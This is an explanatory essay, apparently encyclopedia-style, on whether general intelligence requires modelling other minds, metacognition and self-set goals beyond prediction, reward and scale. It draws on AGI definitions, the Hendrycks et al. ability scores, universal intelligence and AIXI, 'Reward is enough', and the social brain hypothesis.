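# Does general intelligence need more than prediction and scale? Modelling other minds, metacognition and self-set goals

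## What counts as general intelligence and as a cognitive axis

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, and a machine that matched them would usually be called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In recent years, developers have brought AI systems closer to AGI mainly by training large neural networks to predict text, rewarding them for good answers, and adding more computation and data. Some researchers expect this method to produce general intelligence on its own. Others think some capacity is missing but disagree about whether it is understanding other minds, monitoring one's own thinking, choosing one's own goals, or perhaps having a lasting memory and a working model of the world.

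The oldest definitions of artificial general intelligence already differ on whether it includes self-understanding and self-control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, independently coined it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book includes the ability to solve new problems and, unlike Gubrud's, "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

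### How current models learn

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights or parameters. The first stage, pre-training, uses text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 25% and about 0.69 when *p* is 50%. Pre-training lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. Nobody tells the network which passages depend on grammar, chemistry or jealousy, but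 it learns something about each to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

After pre-training, a network can continue text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main sources of reward. The reward depends on people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and on whether the output is correct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can check correctness automatically for many tasks in mathematics and programming. Such a check can reward a method that appears nowhere in the training text, so a model trained this way no longer simply imitates human writing.

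A model also uses computation while it answers. So-called reasoning systems use it to write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and reinforcement learning makes those steps more useful. The Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A system without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and explained away the clues that did not fit. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and answered "coffee bean".

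Scaling means adding computation, data or parameters at any stage of training or use. In pre-training, this means a bigger network, more text and a longer run. In reinforcement learning, it means more problems and more attempts at each. When the system is in use, it means a longer chain of thought, or several attempts from which the system picks one. The Safety Report found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from training after pre-training and from computation during use, and less from model size alone. So a finding that bigger pre-training runs bring smaller gains would not by itself show that scaling has stopped working.

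Developers also wrap models in software that supplies tools, a web browser and stored notes, and call the result an agent. This makes it harder to distinguish scaling a system from adding something to it. For example, if an agent remembers last week's conversation because an engineer connected it to a database, people who agree on every fact about the agent can still disagree about whether the model has gained a memory.

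### Theory of mind, metacognition and goal setting

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. Suppose you move your flatmate's keys from the drawer to a hook while she is out. You know she will look in the drawer, because she thinks the keys are still there. Psychologists call this judgement about her belief explicit theory of mind. If you text her about the hook before she gets home, you are applying that judgement. A person or a machine might make the judgement but fail to apply it.

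Metacognition is knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them. A student revising for an exam uses all three parts. She knows that she forgets dates faster than stories, which is metacognitive knowledge. She is monitoring when she closes the book on chapter four and notices that she could not explain it. She is exercising control when she goes back to chapter four and stops rereading chapter two, which she has already mastered. People often monitor without control, as when someone feels certain that an approach is failing but carries on with it anyway. The reasoning system's answer to the riddle looks like monitoring and control, since it tries candidates and drops them. But a written chain of thought does not establish whether anything inside the model tracks how well its own thinking is going.

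Goal setting is choosing what to pursue, while planning is working out how to reach a goal already given. Someone with a free year who decides to learn the cello, rather than learn Portuguese or do nothing much, has set a goal. Finding a teacher and a practice schedule is planning. The two are easy to confuse because every plan contains smaller goals. A coding agent told to fix a bug may decide to write a test first, and in a sense it has chosen what to do next, but the choice serves a goal it was given. The current dispute is about goals that nobody gave the system.

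Calling modelling other minds, metacognition or self-set goals a cognitive axis is a fairly strong claim, because it means that two systems can differ in that ability while being equal in the others. If every system understood other minds exactly as well as it reasoned, theory of mind and reasoning could be described as a single axis, even though the terms have different meanings. Researchers can check for this with statistical tests on many systems, as psychologists have long done with people. In human testing, "general intelligence" has a technical sense, a common factor behind scores on different tests, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely not referred to that literature.

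### Two lists of ten

Looking for a missing faculty requires a list of faculties, and Burnell and colleagues drew one up from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour, such as planning and resisting habit). They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several basic ones.

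The three disputed capacities are classified differently. Metacognition is a basic faculty, divided into knowledge, monitoring and control. Goal setting and maintenance are a single entry under executive functions, alongside planning. Theory of mind is one entry under social cognition, which is a composite of other faculties. If this classification is right, a system could be strong in the other basic faculties and still lack metacognition, while much of theory of mind should develop along with reasoning, memory and perception.

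However, relying too heavily on this arrangement would be a mistake. Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can do and deliberately leave open how it does it. They say that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, and that metacognitive control sometimes counts as an executive function. They also hypothesize, but have yet to test, that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. The tests needed to check this are limited for all three disputed capacities, which fall within the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, lists these five as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

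Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from human intelligence testing. By their definition, an AGI is at least the equal of a well-educated adult, both in the breadth of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test scores go together. Each ability carries 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. The authors graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

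| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

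These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but people still build on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a frontier model from this table. The pattern that Hendrycks and colleagues call jagged has lasted, with models very strong in some abilities and almost entirely lacking others. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

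The paper places theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning and gives it 2% of the total score. GPT-5 received the full 2% and GPT-4 received none. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the model is asked whether she is likely to be aware of it. This tests almost only explicit theory of mind, and a correct answer doesn't show whether a model would use Mary's ignorance to predict what she does next. The 2% slightly understates the social content of the test, since cognitive empathy is counted under common sense and the reading of facial emotion under vision. Even so, a system with no theory of mind could score 98%. The paper warns of a similar problem with memory, where a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends reporting the whole profile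 beside the total.

Neither metacognition nor goal setting has its own heading. Other headings cover metacognition in part, as in the 4% for avoiding made-up facts, where it helps to know what one does not know (GPT-5 scored zero), but none covers goal setting. The most likely explanation is the source of the list. *A minimal dynamical model* reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's inventory of sixteen broad human abilities, which runs from fluid reasoning to smell and has no entry for either capacity. Intelligence tests give people a task and a reason to do it, so they rarely show whether people could have chosen a task themselves. The absence of both capacities from a list with this source is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence does not need them.

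The two groups also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, give the human comparison group the same tools, and count an added capacity if the system performs well with it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such aids as "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. Their main example is using a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

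*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that lists of faculties are never complete, and that a bundle of narrow capabilities is not obviously the same thing as general intelligence.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, rather than as a list of abilities. The measure takes into account the system's priors (what it has built in), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. Skill alone proves little on this view, because a developer can produce it with enough practice data. The definition doesn't include modelling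 other minds, metacognition or self-set goals, and each would matter only so far as it makes learning more efficient. Chollet does not present this as the one true definition, and the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes a doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. His ARC-AGI puzzles are based on the definition, and the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so it also tests whether the player can find the goals.

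### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that general intelligence needs theory of mind could mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The claim that general intelligence needs theory of mind could mean that a system without theory of mind is by definition not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. No experiment can refute this, because it is a decision about how to use a word, although some such decisions are more sensible than others.

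It could mean that theory of mind is needed *for performance*. Predicting a novel or winning a negotiation is so much easier with a grasp of what people believe that training will produce one. This is a forecast about trained systems, and it supports scaling, because the capacity matters a great deal but doesn't have to be built in specially.

It could also mean that theory of mind is needed *by design*, because ordinary training will leave it out or badly incomplete unless someone builds in a mechanism or an objective for it. This is also a forecast, and it contradicts the previous one. Two people who both say "needed" can therefore disagree about whether to buy more computer chips or look for a new idea, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

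Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework counts metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification, as prerequisites for generality. The framework grades autonomy on a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out, so a system's level does not depend on whether it sets its own goals. Aguilera Briones also finds that neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Chollet states whether performance on request is enough. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, counts autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI and faults language models for lacking persistent goals. But the best-known definition it cites, by Legg and Marcus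 Hutter, concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments and does not require the agent to choose those goals.

The same AI system can count as generally intelligent under one definition but not another. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI has reached AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. This claim can hold if the standard is broad success at tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require it to match the adult on every ability, and the models they tested did not.

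The September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton* shows what happens when people mix these senses. Dwarkesh Patel spoke with Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In a passage quoted in the newsletter post *what is intelligence?*, Sutton said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and cited computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton thought language models have no goals. Patel replied that their goal is next-token prediction, but Sutton answered that this is not a goal.

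Sutton's remark was about the meaning of a word. In his view, a thing without goals is merely behaving, however impressive the behaviour. Patel's reply named the quantity that pre-training optimises, which is a fact about how developers make the model. Both statements can be true. Neither man had yet addressed the questions that an experiment could answer: whether a model trained on long tasks comes to hold a goal steadily and act on it (needed for performance), and whether it will fail to do so until someone gives it a different kind of objective (needed by design). More examples of what language models can do would not have brought the two any closer, because they had not agreed on what would count as a goal.

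A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argued that McCarthy's definition of intelligence does not require an agent's goals to be its own, because an intelligent servant is conceivable. If this is right, a model that achieves a goal set by someone else qualifies as intelligent without choosing any goals itself. An agent that never sets its own goals might still learn less, or get stuck when its instructions run out.

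## The case that prediction, reward and scale are enough

Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from ordinary training at a larger scale. They think understanding other minds and monitoring one's own thinking are needed *for performance* at most, and they expect training to produce both, as it produced a command of grammar. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in a March 2023 interview that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He added that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a network could deduce all of them from next-token prediction.

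Supporters rely on three arguments, about prediction, reward and the history of AI research, but disagree with each other about quite a lot.

### Predicting what minds write

What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a predictor that tracked those beliefs and desires would give better probabilities for the next word than one that didn't. Because pre-training penalises bad probabilities, it should produce something that functions as a model of minds, given enough text and a big enough network.

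Suppose you moved your flatmate's keys from the drawer to a hook while she was out. A story about her reaches the words "she came home and looked in the", and the next word is "drawer". A predictor that tracks her false belief gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9, while one that tracks only the keys gives it 0.1. The loss, −log₂ *p*, is about 0.15 bits for the belief-tracker and 3.32 bits for the key-tracker, a difference of log₂(9), or about 3.2 bits. Training moves the weights towards whatever reduces this loss. The belief-tracker will do worse in stories where she goes straight to the hook. If that happens one time in ten, and each predictor gives its remaining probability to the hook, tracking her belief still lowers the average loss by about 2.5 bits.

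The cruder rule of always picking the place where the keys were first would do equally well on this story. But if you text her about the hook before she gets home, she goes to the hook, and the crude rule's prediction loss is 3.2 bits higher than the loss from tracking her belief. Ordinary text is full of secrets, lies and corrected mistakes, and each new combination makes some shortcut predict badly. Whether enough of these combinations occur to eliminate every shortcut is an empirical question.

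Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried the idea on a toy encyclopedia. Some of its imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles without author labels and trained a small network to predict them. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the time the network wrote what that type would write.

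So a network can learn to represent beliefs that nobody labelled, and its output can depend on them. The toy world makes this easy, since it has only three sets of beliefs and they affect every line. Andreas acknowledges that the real models of 2022 were much less coherent. One produced text in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but the mother had always made it for them.

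The argument from prediction is stronger for theory of mind than for metacognition. Text contains a great deal of evidence about how people sound when they are unsure, but almost none about how often a model trained on it will be wrong, because the text was written before the model existed. A model could therefore learn to express doubt as people do without learning when its own answers are likely to be wrong. Correcting that would take feedback on those answers.

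In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter explain an older version of the argument that uses compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. The best programs of the time could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who know about the world and can follow an argument, managed about 1. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would have to know which replies a person would probably give, so it could pass for a person in conversation. Legg and Hutter also mention the obvious worry that a superb compressor might not easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

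### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, argue that prediction alone could not be enough for an intelligence that pursues goals, because it doesn't choose actions. They also doubt that imitating people could take a system far beyond what people already do. Sutskever disagreed, telling Patel that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to how a person of far greater ability would behave.

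"Reward is enough" argues that an agent trying to maximise only its total reward needs many different abilities to get a lot of it in a rich environment. An agent that succeeds must therefore have those abilities, even though nobody made any of them a separate objective. The paper also argues that the most general way to build such an agent is to let it learn by trial and error.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger, but has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead rivals about the location. Another example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it would have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company to collect pebbles. The paper concludes that the choice of reward may hardly matter, because earning almost any reward in a complex enough world would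 require intelligence.

If "Reward is enough" is right, theory of mind needs no special treatment, because other agents are part of the environment and an agent that anticipates them will usually get more reward. The paper's example of an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles also suggests that general intelligence doesn't require choosing one's ultimate goals. The agent never decides to care about pebbles, but it has to invent many smaller goals in order to collect them.

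However, the claim is only that reward maximisation produces social intelligence *if* the environment requires it. The paper's best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing, and nothing before the end. It learned openings, endgames and how to balance attack and defence in Go, and the same method then worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. But none of these games requires a player to comfort a friend or guess what a stranger has been told.

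### The record of built-in knowledge

The third argument is about what the history of AI research should lead researchers to expect. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computation for search and learning.

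The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He lists space, objects, symmetries and "multiple agents" among the things researchers should stop building in, so he would presumably reject a hand-built theory-of-mind module.

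These cases are impressive, but they support a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw. Sutton objects to building in the *contents* of minds, but he wants developers to build in methods for discovering those contents. A new training objective that rewarded self-monitoring could count as such a method. He also grants that successful vision networks kept some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. The examples mostly come from tasks where success is easy to score. Sutton does not endorse language models in the essay, and he now criticises them for having no goals.

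### A measure that names no faculties

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, gives the view a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment, μ, takes the same history and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

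The formula has no term for memory, planning, theory of mind or metacognition. Each counts only if it brings in reward and so raises V. In one of the paper's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for sixteen times the reward of resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that plans ahead climbs and scores higher. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

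Each additional bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. A world with people in it may need a very long program, unless simple laws of nature generate the people. If it does need one, such a world would add little to the score, and a system could get a high score, though not the highest possible, while being very bad at dealing with people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity that motivates these weights.

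The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. Before each action, it considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and saw no reason why ideal intelligence should not have a simple description, "with most traits of intelligence being emergent".

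Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Even if K were known, calculating the expected rewards would take an impractical amount of computation. AIXI's model of the world also leaves out AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the way it makes decisions, which would be false for an agent running on a real computer.

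A related problem is that AIXI cannot form an exact hypothesis about another AIXI agent. It considers only environments that a program could describe, and no program can describe AIXI.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose a repair in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Their example is two identical copies of an agent, each of which must cooperate or defect. Each copy gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from its copy's will defect, while one that predicts itself as part of the world expects the copy to make the same choice and so cooperates. The repaired agents can also predict each other consistently through any number of layers of "I think that you think", but they still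 need unlimited computation. The theorists had to build self-modelling into the ideal agent, but they did so by widening what it predicts rather than adding a separate faculty.

### Betting on checkable tasks

The leading laboratories combine prediction with reward. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says they are now betting that training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, in thousands of varied environments, will produce a general problem-solver. An environment might be a software project with a missing feature. A thousand copies of a model each try to add the feature in an identical copy of the project, and automatic tests supply the reward.

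Proponents hope that a model will learn more than the tasks it is trained on. To finish a long task, it has to make plans, notice mistakes and keep going when the instructions are ambiguous. Those habits would be useful almost anywhere, and two of them look a lot like metacognitive monitoring and control.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he had written down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including raw computation, plenty of good and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. He thinks reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as pre-training, with steady gains on tasks such as competition mathematics as training grows. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, pointed out that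 the public could see pre-training improve predictably over many orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody has published a comparable law for reinforcement learning.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, also defends this view, with reservations. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice, and he thought it unlikely that a gap between training environments and the real world would block everything.

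Sutskever has become more doubtful about scaling. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now thinks that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research has begun. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would help but would not transform what models can do. This is only a partial reversal, since he told Patel in 2023 that AGI would probably not take exactly the form of the models of the time. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

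### From the limit to feasible training

A perfect predictor of human text would have to predict what people do because of their beliefs. An agent that maximized its reward in a human world would have to deal well with people. It is hard to get from these ideal cases to a system that can be trained with the data and computers available. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

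Suppose, purely for illustration, that one token in a million depends on somebody's false belief, as in the keys example. Tracking beliefs would then lower the average penalty by about 0.000003 bits per token, so a network with limited capacity might do better to learn a more common pattern. But ten trillion tokens would include ten million such cases to learn from. Scaling could therefore plausibly lead a network to learn to track beliefs despite the negligible incentive, though the argument from prediction doesn't establish at what scale this happens.

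Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that depends less on ideal agents. They consider an agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals and whose success rate is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible agent's. An observer can offer the agent carefully chosen either-or goals and use its choices to work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The agent's choices therefore contain a model of its world, however its developers trained it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, which is the normal situation when dealing with other people, whose thoughts are hidden.

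The theorem also guarantees only that a competent agent's model is approximately accurate. If an outcome has probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best success rate. Suppose an agent handles sequences of up to 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. For an outcome with a probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 2 points, so the agent could treat that outcome as impossible and still satisfy the bound. A fairly capable agent could therefore lack a model of rare situations, including rare social ones. The proof also assumes that the agent is already competent, so it doesn't show how much training is needed to reach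 competence.

Several critics replied directly to "Reward is enough". TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeated it without specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, because one can invent a reward to fit almost any behaviour. Silver and colleagues had anticipated it. Their claim was the stronger one that abilities will arise from rewards that don't specify them, and AlphaZero is at least a narrow example.

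Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, social intelligence or language. Silver and colleagues would answer that it explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat animals that don't. This reasonably explains why the ability is useful, but not how a learner finds it in time. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. In the original paper, Silver and colleagues answer that one number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives. This dispute is more about how to specify goals than about whether training will fail to produce some ability.

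The amount of experience models need is a more serious problem. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans during training. The defenders reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so the finished model's speed of learning within a session matters more. Patel agrees that this has been improving, but he still objects that training requires tasks that are repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem, but they can't all run the same election campaign, and a campaign's result arrives months later without showing which decision mattered. For skills like this, the case for prediction, reward and scale depends on habits from repeatable tasks carrying over, which Patel considers an open empirical question.

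John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a different reason when Patel asked why progress might fall short. He said each new model catches up with people in some areas but is still held back because its judgement is worse or it can't check its own work well enough.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the usual method of trial-and-error learning is poorly suited to dealing with other people. It reinforces what worked in the past and so assumes that the environment stays much the same, but people also learn and change their behaviour in response to the agent. The best results in training several agents together have come from pure competition or pure cooperation, while situations with partly conflicting interests, such as most negotiations, remain unsolved. Laboratories mostly use predictive models as a starting point for trial and error.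 Meulemans and colleagues propose instead that the agent keep predicting, including how the others will change and what they expect it to do.

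## The case that intelligence requires modelling other minds

Other people are hard to learn about because they are learning too. Meulemans and colleagues treat this as a weakness of trial-and-error training, but psychologists and biologists in an older tradition treat it as the source of intelligence. On this view, our ancestors became clever mainly because they had to deal with one another, and a system that never faced that demand would be under little pressure to become clever in the same way.

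### Why apes are cleverer than they seem to need

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, observed that apes reason impressively in laboratories, but he had yet to hear of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and found that they had plenty of food, few predators, and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying. Evolution tends to remove abilities that an animal doesn't use, so Humphrey asked what the apes were using their reasoning for.

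Humphrey argues that apes need intelligence to deal with other apes. He suggests that life on Robinson Crusoe's island became really demanding only when Man Friday arrived. An ape gains from keeping its group together and also from outmanoeuvring the other members, so it has to judge what they will do. The evidence for this is ambiguous, and the ape's own actions keep changing it. Humphrey compares the problem to chess, where each move allows several replies and the player has to think through them in advance.

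Practical skills also reach a ceiling in a way that social skills don't. Fishing for termites doesn't get harder as chimpanzees get better at it, but if the better schemers leave more offspring, the next generation faces better schemers. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and expected it to stop when social arguments took up more time than the animals could spare.

The idea is elegant but rested on little systematic evidence. *Animal Social Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Humphrey alongside two earlier sources of the idea and notes that much of this theorising looks informal and anecdotal by today's standards.

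In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed a testable version of this idea, the social brain hypothesis. It holds that keeping track of relationships takes brain tissue, so species that live in larger groups should have a larger neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer). Primates fit the pattern, and the trend among apes predicts groups of about 150 for humans. In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) counts 23 studies of human networks and communities that confirm this figure. He also cites more than 20 brain-imaging studies in which people with larger social networks had larger brain regions that support mentalising, another word for theory of mind. The imaging studies don't settle whether larger brain regions lead to larger networks or the reverse.

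*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) challenged the main correlation, between group size and brain size. It compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did, with fruit eaters having larger brains than leaf eaters. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times, so finding it may reward memory and planning, and fruit also supplies more energy than leaves. If foraging drove brain growth, the physical environment was demanding enough without the need to model other minds.

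Dunbar replies that all but five of more than 50 published analyses link brain size to group size, and that the exceptions share the same statistical mistakes. One is treating a constraint as a cause. A large brain needs a lot of energy, so diet will predict brain size well even if large brains evolved because of social life. He prefers path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect. Four such analyses found that larger groups favoured larger brains, which in turn favoured richer diets.

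The other important mistake is to fit one line to different kinds of primate, which can make a strong relationship between brain size and group size look weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two monkey species score 2 and 2.5 on a measure of brain size and live in groups of 20 and 50, while two ape species score 2.5 and 3 and live in groups of 10 and 40. Within both the monkeys and the apes, group size rises by 60 for each extra point of brain size. But the best single line through all four species rises by only 20 per point, because the apes have larger brains than monkeys that live in groups of the same size.

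The point about pooling seems right to the extent that the groupings are real. The point about causes is less secure, since path analysis still relies on correlations and can miss a cause that nobody measured. Diet and social life may well have reinforced each other. Group size is also a rough stand-in for theory of mind, because an animal might cope with a large group by remembering faces and ranks, without any idea of what the others believe. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila make a related complaint in *A Critical Review of Dunbar's Social Brain Hypothesis*, where they argue that the hypothesis pays too little attention to the mental capacities that make human social life possible.

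### Culture and shared goals

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises cooperation more than scheming. His central idea is shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal together with someone, with each person knowing that the other shares it. Suppose a toddler and her father are looking for a lost toy and he points at a cupboard. She takes the gesture as help with their search, which means she has understood what he is trying to tell her and why. Tomasello argues that other apes understand a fair amount about what others see and want, but rarely share goals in this way.

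Tomasello argues that this difference explains why human culture accumulates. A child who understands what an adult is trying to do with a tool can reproduce the method, drop the accidental parts and perhaps improve it, and the next child starts from the improved version. Tomasello calls this preservation of knowledge a "ratchet", a word Humphrey uses for a process that increases brainpower.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes language models as the cultural ratchet "made computationally active", because their training text is the accumulated output of human social life. This gives mixed support to the claim that intelligence requires understanding other minds. People may have needed that understanding to build up culture, but a model receives the written results all at once, with no teacher to understand. It may still need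 theory of mind to use those results well, and the argument from prediction is one reason to think that theory of mind would at least help.

### Predicting other predictors

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, makes the most ambitious version of the case. Like Sutskever, he starts from prediction. In 2015 his team was building software to suggest the next word on Android phones. Everyone involved knew that perfect suggestions would require general intelligence, but nobody expected training a better suggester to produce it. Antikythera's *Introduction*, the opening of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, describes how LaMDA, a Google chatbot, changed his mind in 2021. He now holds that prediction and intelligence are the same thing.

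In one of his test sentences, Jen hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, so her friends decide to do something. To complete the sentence sensibly, a predictor has to model both Jen's feelings and her friends' beliefs about them.

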